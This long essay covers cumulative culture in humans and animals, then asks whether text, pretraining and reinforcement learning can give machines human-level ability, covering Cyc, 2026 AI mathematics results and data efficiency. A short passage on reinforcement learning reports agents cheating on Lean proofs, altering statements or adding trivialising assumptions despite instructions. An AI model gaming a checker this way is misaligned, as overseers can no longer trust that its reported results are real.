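Suppose a group's inventions add 3 per cent to its stock of techniques each generation (g), while imperfect copying loses 10 per cent (l). The stock shrinks by 7 per cent a generation until only the techniques that people can easily rediscover alone remain. If better copying reduces l to 1 per cent, the stock grows by 2 per cent a generation and doubles every 35 generations, even though the group's members are no more inventive. A fairly small improvement in copying could move a species from stagnation to steady growth.

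Researchers call the build-up of culture over generations the ratchet effect, because each generation starts from what earlier ones achieved and does not slip back. Accurate copying gives people longer to improve a technique. A technique that each generation passes on with probability 0.9 lasts ten generations on average, while one passed on with probability 0.99 lasts a hundred. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, considered copying alongside invention, modification and loss, and concluded that accurate copying matters most.

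Teaching makes copying more accurate, and choosing the right people to copy makes improvement more likely. Derex (2026) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture* that people tend to copy whoever seems most successful, so better methods can spread even if nobody understands why they work. In 2019 Derex and colleagues tested this by asking chains of volunteers to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track faster. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the volunteers' understanding of the physics did not improve.

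Some improvement is possible without close copying, because someone can often work out how to make a simple pot by looking at a finished one. *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports an experiment in which 700 people in 70 small groups built paper aeroplanes. The researchers varied what each person could learn from the others, and learning accumulated even without some kinds of social information that psychologists had commonly assumed to be essential. But a paper aeroplane's folds are visible, so it is easier to reproduce than a bronze axe, which does not show which metals went into it or how hot the furnace was.

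### Culture and the growth of the brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture also helped to produce the human brain. Once groups of our ancestors held useful knowledge that no individual could work out alone, individuals who were better at learning from others left more children. Selection then favoured larger brains, longer childhoods and a tendency to watch skilled people closely. People with these traits could remember more and copy it better, so their shared knowledge grew, which made being good at learning even more useful.

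This loop may help explain why other lineages did not evolve the same way. A brain for learning from others uses a lot of energy and brings little benefit until the others know something worth learning, and they will not know much until they have such brains. Henrich thinks our ancestors overcame this obstacle through an unusual combination of circumstances, including life on the ground and larger groups. That is plausible, but it happened only once, so nobody can check whether such circumstances usually have this result.

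Some indirect evidence comes from orangutans. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos, in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and explored more cautiously. We would expect this if more chances to learn from others had led to selection for better learning in general. But the two species also differ in other ways, such as the food supply in their native forests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sociability.

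If Henrich is right, there may be no definite answer to what share of human ability comes from culture. Brain and culture multiply each other's effects, so the question is a little like asking what share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. We can still see what happens when only the culture changes, because psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, with some access to human culture. Keith and Catherine Hayes spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee called Viki to speak, and she learned about four words. Other apes later learned a hundred or more signs or symbols, but none acquired anything close to an adult human's knowledge. So human surroundings are not enough unless the learner is able to use them.

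### Children against apes

To find out what this ability consists of, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, the physical tasks involved space, quantity and causes, such as judging whether a tool would work. The social tasks involved solving problems by imitation, communicating without words and interpreting what others were doing. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better than either ape on the social ones.

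Herrmann and colleagues think children have an early, specialised ability to learn from others, which lets them learn everything else. They concluded that people are not simply more intelligent in general. This fits well with the premise that much of human ability comes from culture, but conflicts with Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposal that humans mainly gained general capacity.

The evidence for equality on the physical tasks is weaker than it looks. The children were toddlers, while many of the apes were adults, so a general human advantage could still have been developing. The tests may also be too coarse to detect large differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*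 found that ravens also did about as well as apes on similar tests. If macaques and chimpanzees get similar scores, a similar score for a toddler is weak evidence that its general ability is close to a chimpanzee's. The social tests have a different problem because the experimenters were human, so the apes had to interpret the behaviour of another species.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchins and children, who could learn from others of their own species. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial released the best. The chimpanzees and capuchins received carrot, apple and grapes, while the children received increasingly attractive stickers. Only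 the children generally mastered the box.

After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the second. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. Fifteen of the 35 children, aged three and four, reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other which button to push 23 times and gave away 215 stickers, while no ape or monkey voluntarily gave another any food. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. The researchers also tested whether theft, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward explained the apes' failure, and found little evidence for any of these.

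However, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later gave the same box to 35 children, one at a time, for 20 minutes each (*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, 2020). Some reached the final stage without help, so the box does not test whether children can acquire something that no child could invent, though help from others may have made success more likely. In a different task, Reindl and Tennie asked chains of young children to build towers, and the towers did not improve beyond what individual children could build (*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, 2018).

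Young children are poor inventors. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, note that until they are eight or nine, children working alone seem no better at making tools than other species that use tools flexibly. One such task is bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has done. But children copy others much more readily than apes do, even when the action is useless. If an adult taps a box before raking out a reward, children tend to tap it too, whereas chimpanzees skip the tap. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and it is sensible when a learner cannot tell which steps in a process matter.

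A learner must also be willing to give up an old method. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most chimpanzees that had practised a slow way of opening a box kept using it after seeing a faster one. Most switched only when researchers made the old way much worse. But in a similar experiment with children aged three to five, described in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most switched to the better method. A group whose members rarely switch will have a low g however well they copy.

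### People who lack part of their culture

Some people have an ordinary human brain but lack one particular piece of culture. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied adults in Nicaragua who had been deaf from birth and had learned neither Spanish nor a conventional sign language. They communicated through their own gestures, which had no counting system. They held jobs, used money and lived among people who counted, yet Spaepen said in KUNC's *Without Language, Large Numbers Don't Add Up* (2011) that they were fine up to three and began to "fall apart" beyond it. They could still tell roughly how many things there were.

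This is good evidence that exact large numbers come from culture, because living in a society that used numbers was not enough for these adults to acquire them. Pitt (2022) describes the same pattern among the Pirahã and Mundurukú of the Amazon, who have no words for large exact numbers and can reproduce a set exactly only up to about four objects. But only four adults took part in the Nicaraguan study, according to TIME's *Why Language Has More to Do with Math than You Think*, and they had also missed much else that people learn through a shared language. The finding is compatible with the view of Spelke, one of the researchers, that people inherit a basic sense of number. Culture seems to make that sense much more powerful.

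Schooling has a measurable effect on more general abilities. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Children who do well on tests tend to stay at school longer, so the studies tried to separate the effect of schooling from the effect of prior ability. Some adjusted for earlier test scores, while others compared children on either side of a change in the school-leaving age, or children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

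The estimate probably understates culture's contribution, because even the people with less schooling had language, numbers, books and educated neighbours. The effect of an extra year of school is a poor guide to the effect of removing all of that. Schooling may also improve the particular skills tested more than general reasoning, in which case the gain in IQ would overstate the gain in intelligence.

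Stories of feral children can't show how much ability people would have without culture because, as with Genie, nobody can separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of abuse, isolation or an earlier disability. Most of the older stories also come from unreliable witnesses.

Cases of competent adults in unfamiliar country avoid some of these problems. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long found enough to eat. They ate nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 in the body, probably without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did. Henrich uses their deaths to argue that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge. But the explorers were already exhausted, and people remember disastrous expeditions better than those whose members coped.

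### Tasmania and the number of minds

Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a smaller range of tools than mainland Aboriginal people. Archaeologists have found that the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and eating fish several thousand years earlier. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich suggested that a population of perhaps 4,000 was too small to maintain the more difficult skills.

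In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but results vary by an amount β, and occasionally someone does better than the model. The more people try, the better the best attempt will be. If N people try, average skill changes in each generation by about

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if the population size, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). That threshold is about 1,700 people for a skill with α/β equal to 8, and about 4,600 for a slightly harder skill with a ratio of 9. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep improving at the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if no one's intelligence changed.

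Critics doubt both the history and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on their numbers. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues added in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that several tools Tasmanians supposedly lost may never have reached the island. People may have made fewer bone tools because a warmer climate reduced the need for sewn clothing, and they may have stopped fishing because other food gave more energy for the effort. The critics also pointed out that many people learn skills from their parents rather than from the most skilled person in the population. If everyone did that, population size would matter much less.

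Evidence from outside Tasmania is mixed. A 2010 study by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones, but comparisons of hunter-gatherers in other regions have often found no effect of population size. The critics' alternative explanations make Tasmania weak evidence that isolation destroys knowledge. They weaken the general claim about culture much less, because even on their account, people with the same kind of brain had very different technologies.

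### Reasoning first

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. *The cognitive niche* (2010) develops an idea from John Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences against being eaten, but this takes many generations. A person who understands cause and effect can devise a trap, a poison or a way of cooking a toxic root within one lifetime, so these defences cannot evolve fast enough to keep up. Such knowledge is also worth sharing, because people who share it still have it. Pinker therefore thinks intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more useful. In his view, culture accumulates because the people who transmit it are already good at reasoning.

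Boyd, Henrich and Peter Richerson replied in 2011 that culture often solves problems no individual understands. The wheel experiment and many traditional ways of processing poisonous plants support this view. Laland and Seed add that even today's adults understand simple tools poorly. But keeping whatever happens to work has limits. A device with several new parts may do nothing useful until all of them are in place, so someone has to imagine how they will work together. Derex regards the role of causal reasoning as an open question. Its role probably depends on the period, because blind variation might have produced a better spear, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a jet engine.

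Recent work suggests that some of this reasoning is very old. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about which of two boxes held food, then let them choose one. Next they gave a clue that favoured the other box and let the chimpanzees choose again. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They could also discount an earlier clue once they learned that it was misleading.

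The chimpanzee experiment partly supports Pinker, since it suggests that our ancestors could weigh evidence before they had much culture. But if chimpanzees can revise beliefs sensibly and still have no science, then that ability isn't enough to produce science. Pinker's argument therefore needs human reasoning to be much more powerful than theirs. That may well be true, but the experiment used a choice between two boxes, so it can't measure the difference.

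### What other animals learn from each other

Many researchers used to think that only humans could learn from others what they could not invent alone. Two experiments published in 2024 cast serious doubt on this. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them. The researchers installed a kind of vending machine in two enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and within two months 14 others had learned to do it.

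The skill did not spread easily. Every chimpanzee that learned it had watched at least nine successes, and another watched 406 without learning. van Leeuwen and colleagues say they do not know exactly what the learners copied. The chimpanzees may have learned from others which objects mattered and where to use them, then worked out the movements themselves. In a 2023 experiment, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make stone tools under any of six teaching conditions (*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*).

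The other experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), used a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Whole colonies failed to open it in 12 or 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned from the demonstrators, although they never received a reward for the first step.

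All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed through both tabs in one movement. A bee that followed closely made the same movement and soon reached the sugar, so it did not have to understand or deliberately imitate anything. Since an animal with about a million neurons can learn something that is too hard for it to invent, this ability is not evidence of great intelligence. The bees learned one finished technique and did not improve it, so the experiment does not show that they have cumulative culture.

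Wild chimpanzees may have some cumulative culture, in which new techniques build on older ones. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that several of their techniques, including nut-cracking and some ways of extracting honey, look like additions to simpler ones. Nobody has watched these techniques develop, so their history is inferred. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said that cumulative culture is extremely rare in other species, if it exists at all, but that the evidence does not rule it out in chimpanzees.

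### An open-ended culture

Other animals may have the beginnings of cumulative culture, but Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman, whose 2025 proposal Derex discusses, think human culture is unusual because it is open-ended. A tradition can improve for many generations and then stop when it reaches the best available method, as might happen when birds find the shortest route home. Human culture keeps producing new kinds of things. People can refine a spear-thrower, which works as a lever, until it is nearly perfect, but small improvements won't turn it into a bow, which depends on the energy stored in bent wood.

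Morgan and Feldman's proposal still depends partly on the abilities of individuals. Derex suggests that open-ended culture may require people to set new goals, build ideas out of reusable parts and see analogies between different problems. If these abilities are inborn and specific to humans, the premise about cortex needs a substantial addition. They might instead come from greater memory and general learning, as Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect, or partly from culture itself. For example, learning a language gives children practice in combining parts, and learning arithmetic gives them a method that works for both sheep and coins.

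If culture accounts for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, an artificial learner might not need to be exceptionally inventive. Individual people invent very little, and a child who hasn't been shown how to bend a wire into a hook does no better than a crow. But the learner would still have to absorb a great deal, including procedures whose purpose it cannot see, and judge when a new method is better than an old one. The difficulties of Viki, a chimpanzee raised in a human home, show that exposure to culture does not guarantee these abilities.

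It is harder to say how well a machine would need to extend culture. Few adults ever add a technique that outlives them, so a machine could match an educated adult without making regular discoveries. It would still need to make smaller extensions, such as adapting a known repair to an unfamiliar engine or noticing that last year's method no longer suits this year's customers. A small minority can make enough larger additions to keep g above l for everyone. A population of machines that absorbed everything people know but never added anything would have a g of zero. It could do most existing jobs but would depend on people for every new technique.

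## Can written knowledge give a machine what culture gives a person?

Engineers have tried two different ways of giving machines recorded knowledge. One is to write it by hand in a language a computer can reason with. The other is to train a neural network to learn it from documents that people wrote for each other.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His examples in *CYC* (Lenat 1995) include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books rarely state such things, because writers assume readers already know them.

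Readers need this knowledge all the time, though. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat thought statistics about words could not settle such cases, so a program would have to know a great deal before it could learn from text. He planned to write a million rules by hand and, starting in the mid-1990s, have the program acquire the rest by reading.

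Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how staff wrote Cyc's rules. They looked through random passages for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" refers to the horse, though it would refer to the barn if the roof were wet. The staff would note that horses have heads, generalise this to animals, and translate the result into formal logic. Cyc could then combine such rules into an argument, and anyone could inspect each inference. Told that a person sees their daughter take her first step, it could conclude that the person is probably smiling, because people love their children and are happy when those they love achieve something.

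Liu reports in *Cyc* that after 40 years the project had taken 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars and produced 30 million rules. That comes to about seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule, so individual rules took fairly little money or time. Lenat also got about 30 times as many rules as he had planned. But the second stage, in which Cyc would learn mostly by reading, never replaced the first. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described a collection of rules that people wrote and checked by hand, with some help from software.

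Reasoning with the rules was also much harder than storing them. A logical language that can express ordinary thoughts, such as what one government wants another to believe, allows an enormous number of inferences. Cyc could derive tens of billions of conclusions in a single step. Its general theorem prover, which could in principle answer any question whose answer followed from the rules, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team turned the prover off in about 2013.

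The Cyc team relied instead on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, including ones for quadratic equations and for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. So the team had to supply ways of thinking as well as facts, and there was no obvious point at which the list would be complete.

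MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use. Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that it has general intelligence, and says that the company's secrecy made matters worse. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus defends the project's aim. He does not expect Cyc to replace language models, but he thinks machines still need a way to represent common sense and reason about it. He may be right, but language models now handle many sentences like the one about the demonstrators without anyone writing the rules first. Lenat's main reason for thinking that hand-written knowledge had to come first was therefore mistaken.

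### What prediction forces a network to learn

Pretraining avoids much of Cyc's difficulty because nobody has to state the knowledge. In another of Lenat's examples, Mary pours water into a kettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. Suppose a training passage says that she "poured the hot water into her teacup", and the network has to predict "hot". If it gives that word a probability p of 0.02, the penalty, −ln p, is about 3.9. If it has learned to take the whistling kettle into account and gives the word a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.2.

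Common sense affects which words writers choose even when they never state it, so a network can learn some of it by predicting those words. For example, it can learn that a whistling kettle contains hot water without reading a sentence that says so, because many passages about kettles also mention steam, burns or tea, and each one slightly adjusts the network's parameters.

Prediction can also favour learning a procedure. Suppose a document contains "347 + 285 = 632". A network that cannot add, and only spreads its probability over the possible sums of two three-digit numbers, would have a penalty of about 7 for the whole answer. It could memorise this answer, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and memorising one answer does not help with the other pairs. A method of adding lowers the penalty on all of them and may take fewer parameters than a long list of answers.

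Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation describes "grokking", which sometimes happens when networks are trained. A network first memorises its training examples perfectly and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to get new examples right. Hammond attributes this to the network eventually learning a simpler rule that covers all the data.

Patterns of reasoning help with prediction for a similar reason. A network can predict the next line of a worked physics problem much more easily if it can carry out that step. Text also contains replies to objections, corrections of mistakes and explanations of why one diagnosis is more likely than another. A network that has learned these patterns can write out its own intermediate steps and use them to work towards an answer.

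However, training pushes a network harder to learn skills that help more often. A difficult skill that lowered the penalty by 3 at one token in ten million would lower the average penalty by only 0.0000003. A small improvement in punctuation that lowered the penalty by 0.01 at one token in 20 would lower the average by 0.0005, more than 1,600 times as much. A network can therefore predict text very well on average and still lack a rarely needed skill that matters a great deal to an engineer or a doctor.

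### What text leaves out

Some knowledge is missing from text because it is hard to put into words. Lenat and Marcus concede that a language such as English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) notes more broadly that culture passes between people through demonstrations, hand-made models and examples of a practice as well as through words. Philosophers use Michael Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people have but cannot fully describe.

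Tacit knowledge matters even in physics. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using only written sources, and those who did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. These scientists were experts who could read everything in print on the subject, so a machine trained only on the same papers would probably have had the same difficulty.

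Text also contains too few failures. Suppose ten chemistry labs try a method, nine get nothing, and the tenth gets a good result by luck and publishes it. The literature then records one success and no failures, but a chemist who talks to colleagues at conferences may hear about several of the nine failures. Mathematicians likewise leave most of their dead ends out of their published proofs.

An apprentice sees many of these dead ends. She watches an experienced colleague abandon an approach, tries the work herself, and has her mistakes corrected. Pretraining corrects a network's predictions of what people wrote, not its attempts at a job.

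Much of the missing knowledge could be recorded. A company could keep notes of failed experiments, film its technicians or save the comments that senior staff make on drafts. Nobody has a good estimate of how much ordinary cognitive work depends on knowledge that can't be recorded. Mathematics probably depends on it less than most fields do, because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a machine could do a job such as managing a hospital ward.

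### Libraries and minds

Even a complete record might not be enough if Gopnik is right that large models are cultural technologies and not minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to libraries. A market price, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, though the market has no mind. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

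Farrell and colleagues argue that such technologies are useful only because people can do things the technologies cannot. People act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that making current AI models larger will not produce these abilities. They accept that some artificial system could have them in principle, since human brains do. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, takes the same position and calls it a "category error" to see large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

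The comparison describes one use of these models well, but something can pass on culture and also think. A good teacher spends most of her time passing on what others discovered, but that doesn't mean she can't discover anything herself. Likewise, we can't tell what a system can do with its knowledge just from where that knowledge came from. Farrell and colleagues also say that models simply sample text and have no conception of truth. That description fits a model that has only been pretrained much better than one also trained on whether its answers are correct.

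Their argument that models depend on people is stronger. People wrote the text the models learned from, rated their answers, and usually decide what to ask them. If models can only pass on what people have found, they should be good at imitation but bad at innovation.

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik tested a version of this prediction in 2023. They asked children, adults and several models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot would work. The models were good at judging which objects usually go together but worse than people at finding the new use. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Test questions and their answers can also end up in later training data, which makes problems that nobody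 has solved a better test.

### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning supplies part of what text leaves out, because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose a developer has a pretrained model write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem. A program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. If two are correct, the average reward is 1/8. In a common version of the method, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

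advantage = reward − average reward

Training makes every token in the two correct solutions more likely, with a weight of 7/8, and every token in the other 14 less likely, with a weight of 1/8. Over many problems, the model comes to favour steps that tend to lead to correct answers, such as trying a simple case first or going back when an approach fails.

This training partly just makes the model do more often what it could already do, but that can make a very large difference. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 90 per cent, it will finish about one attempt in three. Pretraining still has to come first, because a model that finds a solution once in a million attempts will almost certainly earn no reward in 16 attempts.

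The checker also has to be hard to fool, because training rewards whatever passes. Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step of a proof. Even then, a model may try to prove a slightly different statement or add an assumption that makes the problem trivial. The Next Web reports that when Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14 per cent cheated after being told not to.

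Programs can be tested automatically, at least in part. A business plan, a history lesson or a decision about which patient to see first is much harder to check, and the results may take years to appear. Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to add most to recorded knowledge where checking is quick and easy.

### Discoveries in 2026

An earlier supposed AI discovery turned out to be the result of a literature search. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, which was useful but did not require it to solve the problems itself.

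The results announced on 1 August 2026 are much harder to explain this way. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had made ten advances in mathematics. None had been peer reviewed, but Bloom called them "big news". One addressed the soficity problem with a proof that some groups (the algebraic structures that describe symmetry) cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets.

Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and attributes the success to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had led to solutions of other important problems.

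If combining two known ideas to prove a new theorem counts as "only recombining", then much of human mathematics is only recombination too. The claim that models only recombine is testable if it means that they can only return answers someone has already found, and in mathematics that now looks false.

How often models can do this is less clear, because companies choose which successes to announce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but did not disclose how many. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a better test. Bloom chose 68 important Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean. They could use an offline collection of mathematics papers but not the internet.

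A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different arrangements of the software around it. This brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved the original two problems on every attempt and the other three on some attempts. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. So at this level, success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck.

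The requirement to use Lean counts against the models, because a model might have the right idea and still score zero. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of that length came from proving a known result that was missing from Lean's library.

Progress after the first run was fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, in 372 groups. Counting each group as one success gives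 a success rate of about 9 per cent, but this is only a rough figure because a group is not the same as a problem.

OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a company representative's estimate that about half the results had not been fully verified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. The three withdrawals are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only what the company found in the first day, and experts often need months or years to review a major result.

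The largest claim remains less certain. In September, OpenAI said that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to Kakaes in *Transformation*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents in the work. In October, Mint still called it a "proposed solution". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and The Next Web reported a denial from OpenAI. The New York Times described a similar dispute over whether an Anthropic model had made an enzyme discovery on its own.

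These disputes bear on the cultural-technology view. If the main idea of a correct proof came from someone's unpublished notes, the model would have passed on that idea and worked out its consequences. Checking the proof in Lean cannot show where the idea came from. To find out, researchers would need records of what the model was trained on, what it was given during the work, and what people suggested to it.

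People also still choose most of the questions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi relays a report that two other models later proved the soficity result in ordinary chats, and he suggests that asking the right question is often the main obstacle. The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. The 2026 results therefore fall well short of the standard of Farrell and colleagues, which includes setting new goals. This shortfall matters less for human-level AI, because most employees work on problems someone else has chosen.

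A discovery adds to culture only if others can learn from it. Mint reports that mathematicians doubt whether AI solutions are clear enough to build on, though the techniques Quanta described spread within days. Models may also be able to learn from one another more directly. Epoch warns that published solutions will eventually enter later models' training data and spoil its test. Later models would then also inherit earlier models' discoveries, along with any errors that nobody had caught.

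## Do machines need far more data than people?

Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Critics take this as evidence that the models' learning procedure lacks something brains have. If they are right, a hard ingredient of human-level AI is still missing. The need for so much data matters most where little exists, such as inside a single company, in a new science, or in a job that changed last month.

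### Words and bytes

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so by early adolescence a child has heard or read something like 100 million. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words:

(2.7 × 10¹³) / 10⁸ = 270,000

A person who read 250 words a minute and never slept would need about 205,000 years to get through that much text.

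The ratio exaggerates the gap, because Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects and far more law, chemistry and computer code than any 12-year-old knows. A fairer question is how much text a model needs to reach a particular level of skill. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) found that 10 to 100 million words were enough for a model to learn most of the tested features of grammar and meaning, but common sense took far more. So models seem much closer to children in learning grammar than in learning about the world, and children get much of that knowledge from things other than words.

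Yann LeCun therefore counts what comes in through the senses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At about four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly the same amount of data as a small child has taken in by LeCun's count. LeCun concludes that text alone can't produce human-level AI, but the comparison also weakens the claim that models use data wastefully.

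Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing from it. A screen of random static has more unpredictable bytes than any film, but it contains nothing to learn. Text is much denser because a writer has already picked out what is worth saying. A sentence as short as "the bridge is closed" can save someone an hour's walk.

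We could instead count the information that people act on. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people use only about 10 bits a second in activities from typing to playing video games. At that rate, a four-year-old has used about 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure.

| Measure | Person | Qwen3 | Qwen3 relative to person |
|---|---|---|---|
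| Words | 100 million by early adolescence | 27 trillion | 270,000 times |
| Bytes from the eyes, against bytes of text | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ by age four | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about equal |
| Bytes acted on, against bytes of text | 7.2 × 10⁷ by age four | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 million times |

How much a learner can get from an experience depends on what it already knows and what it is trying to predict, so none of these numbers is the right one. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they learn to talk and reason. So visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words.

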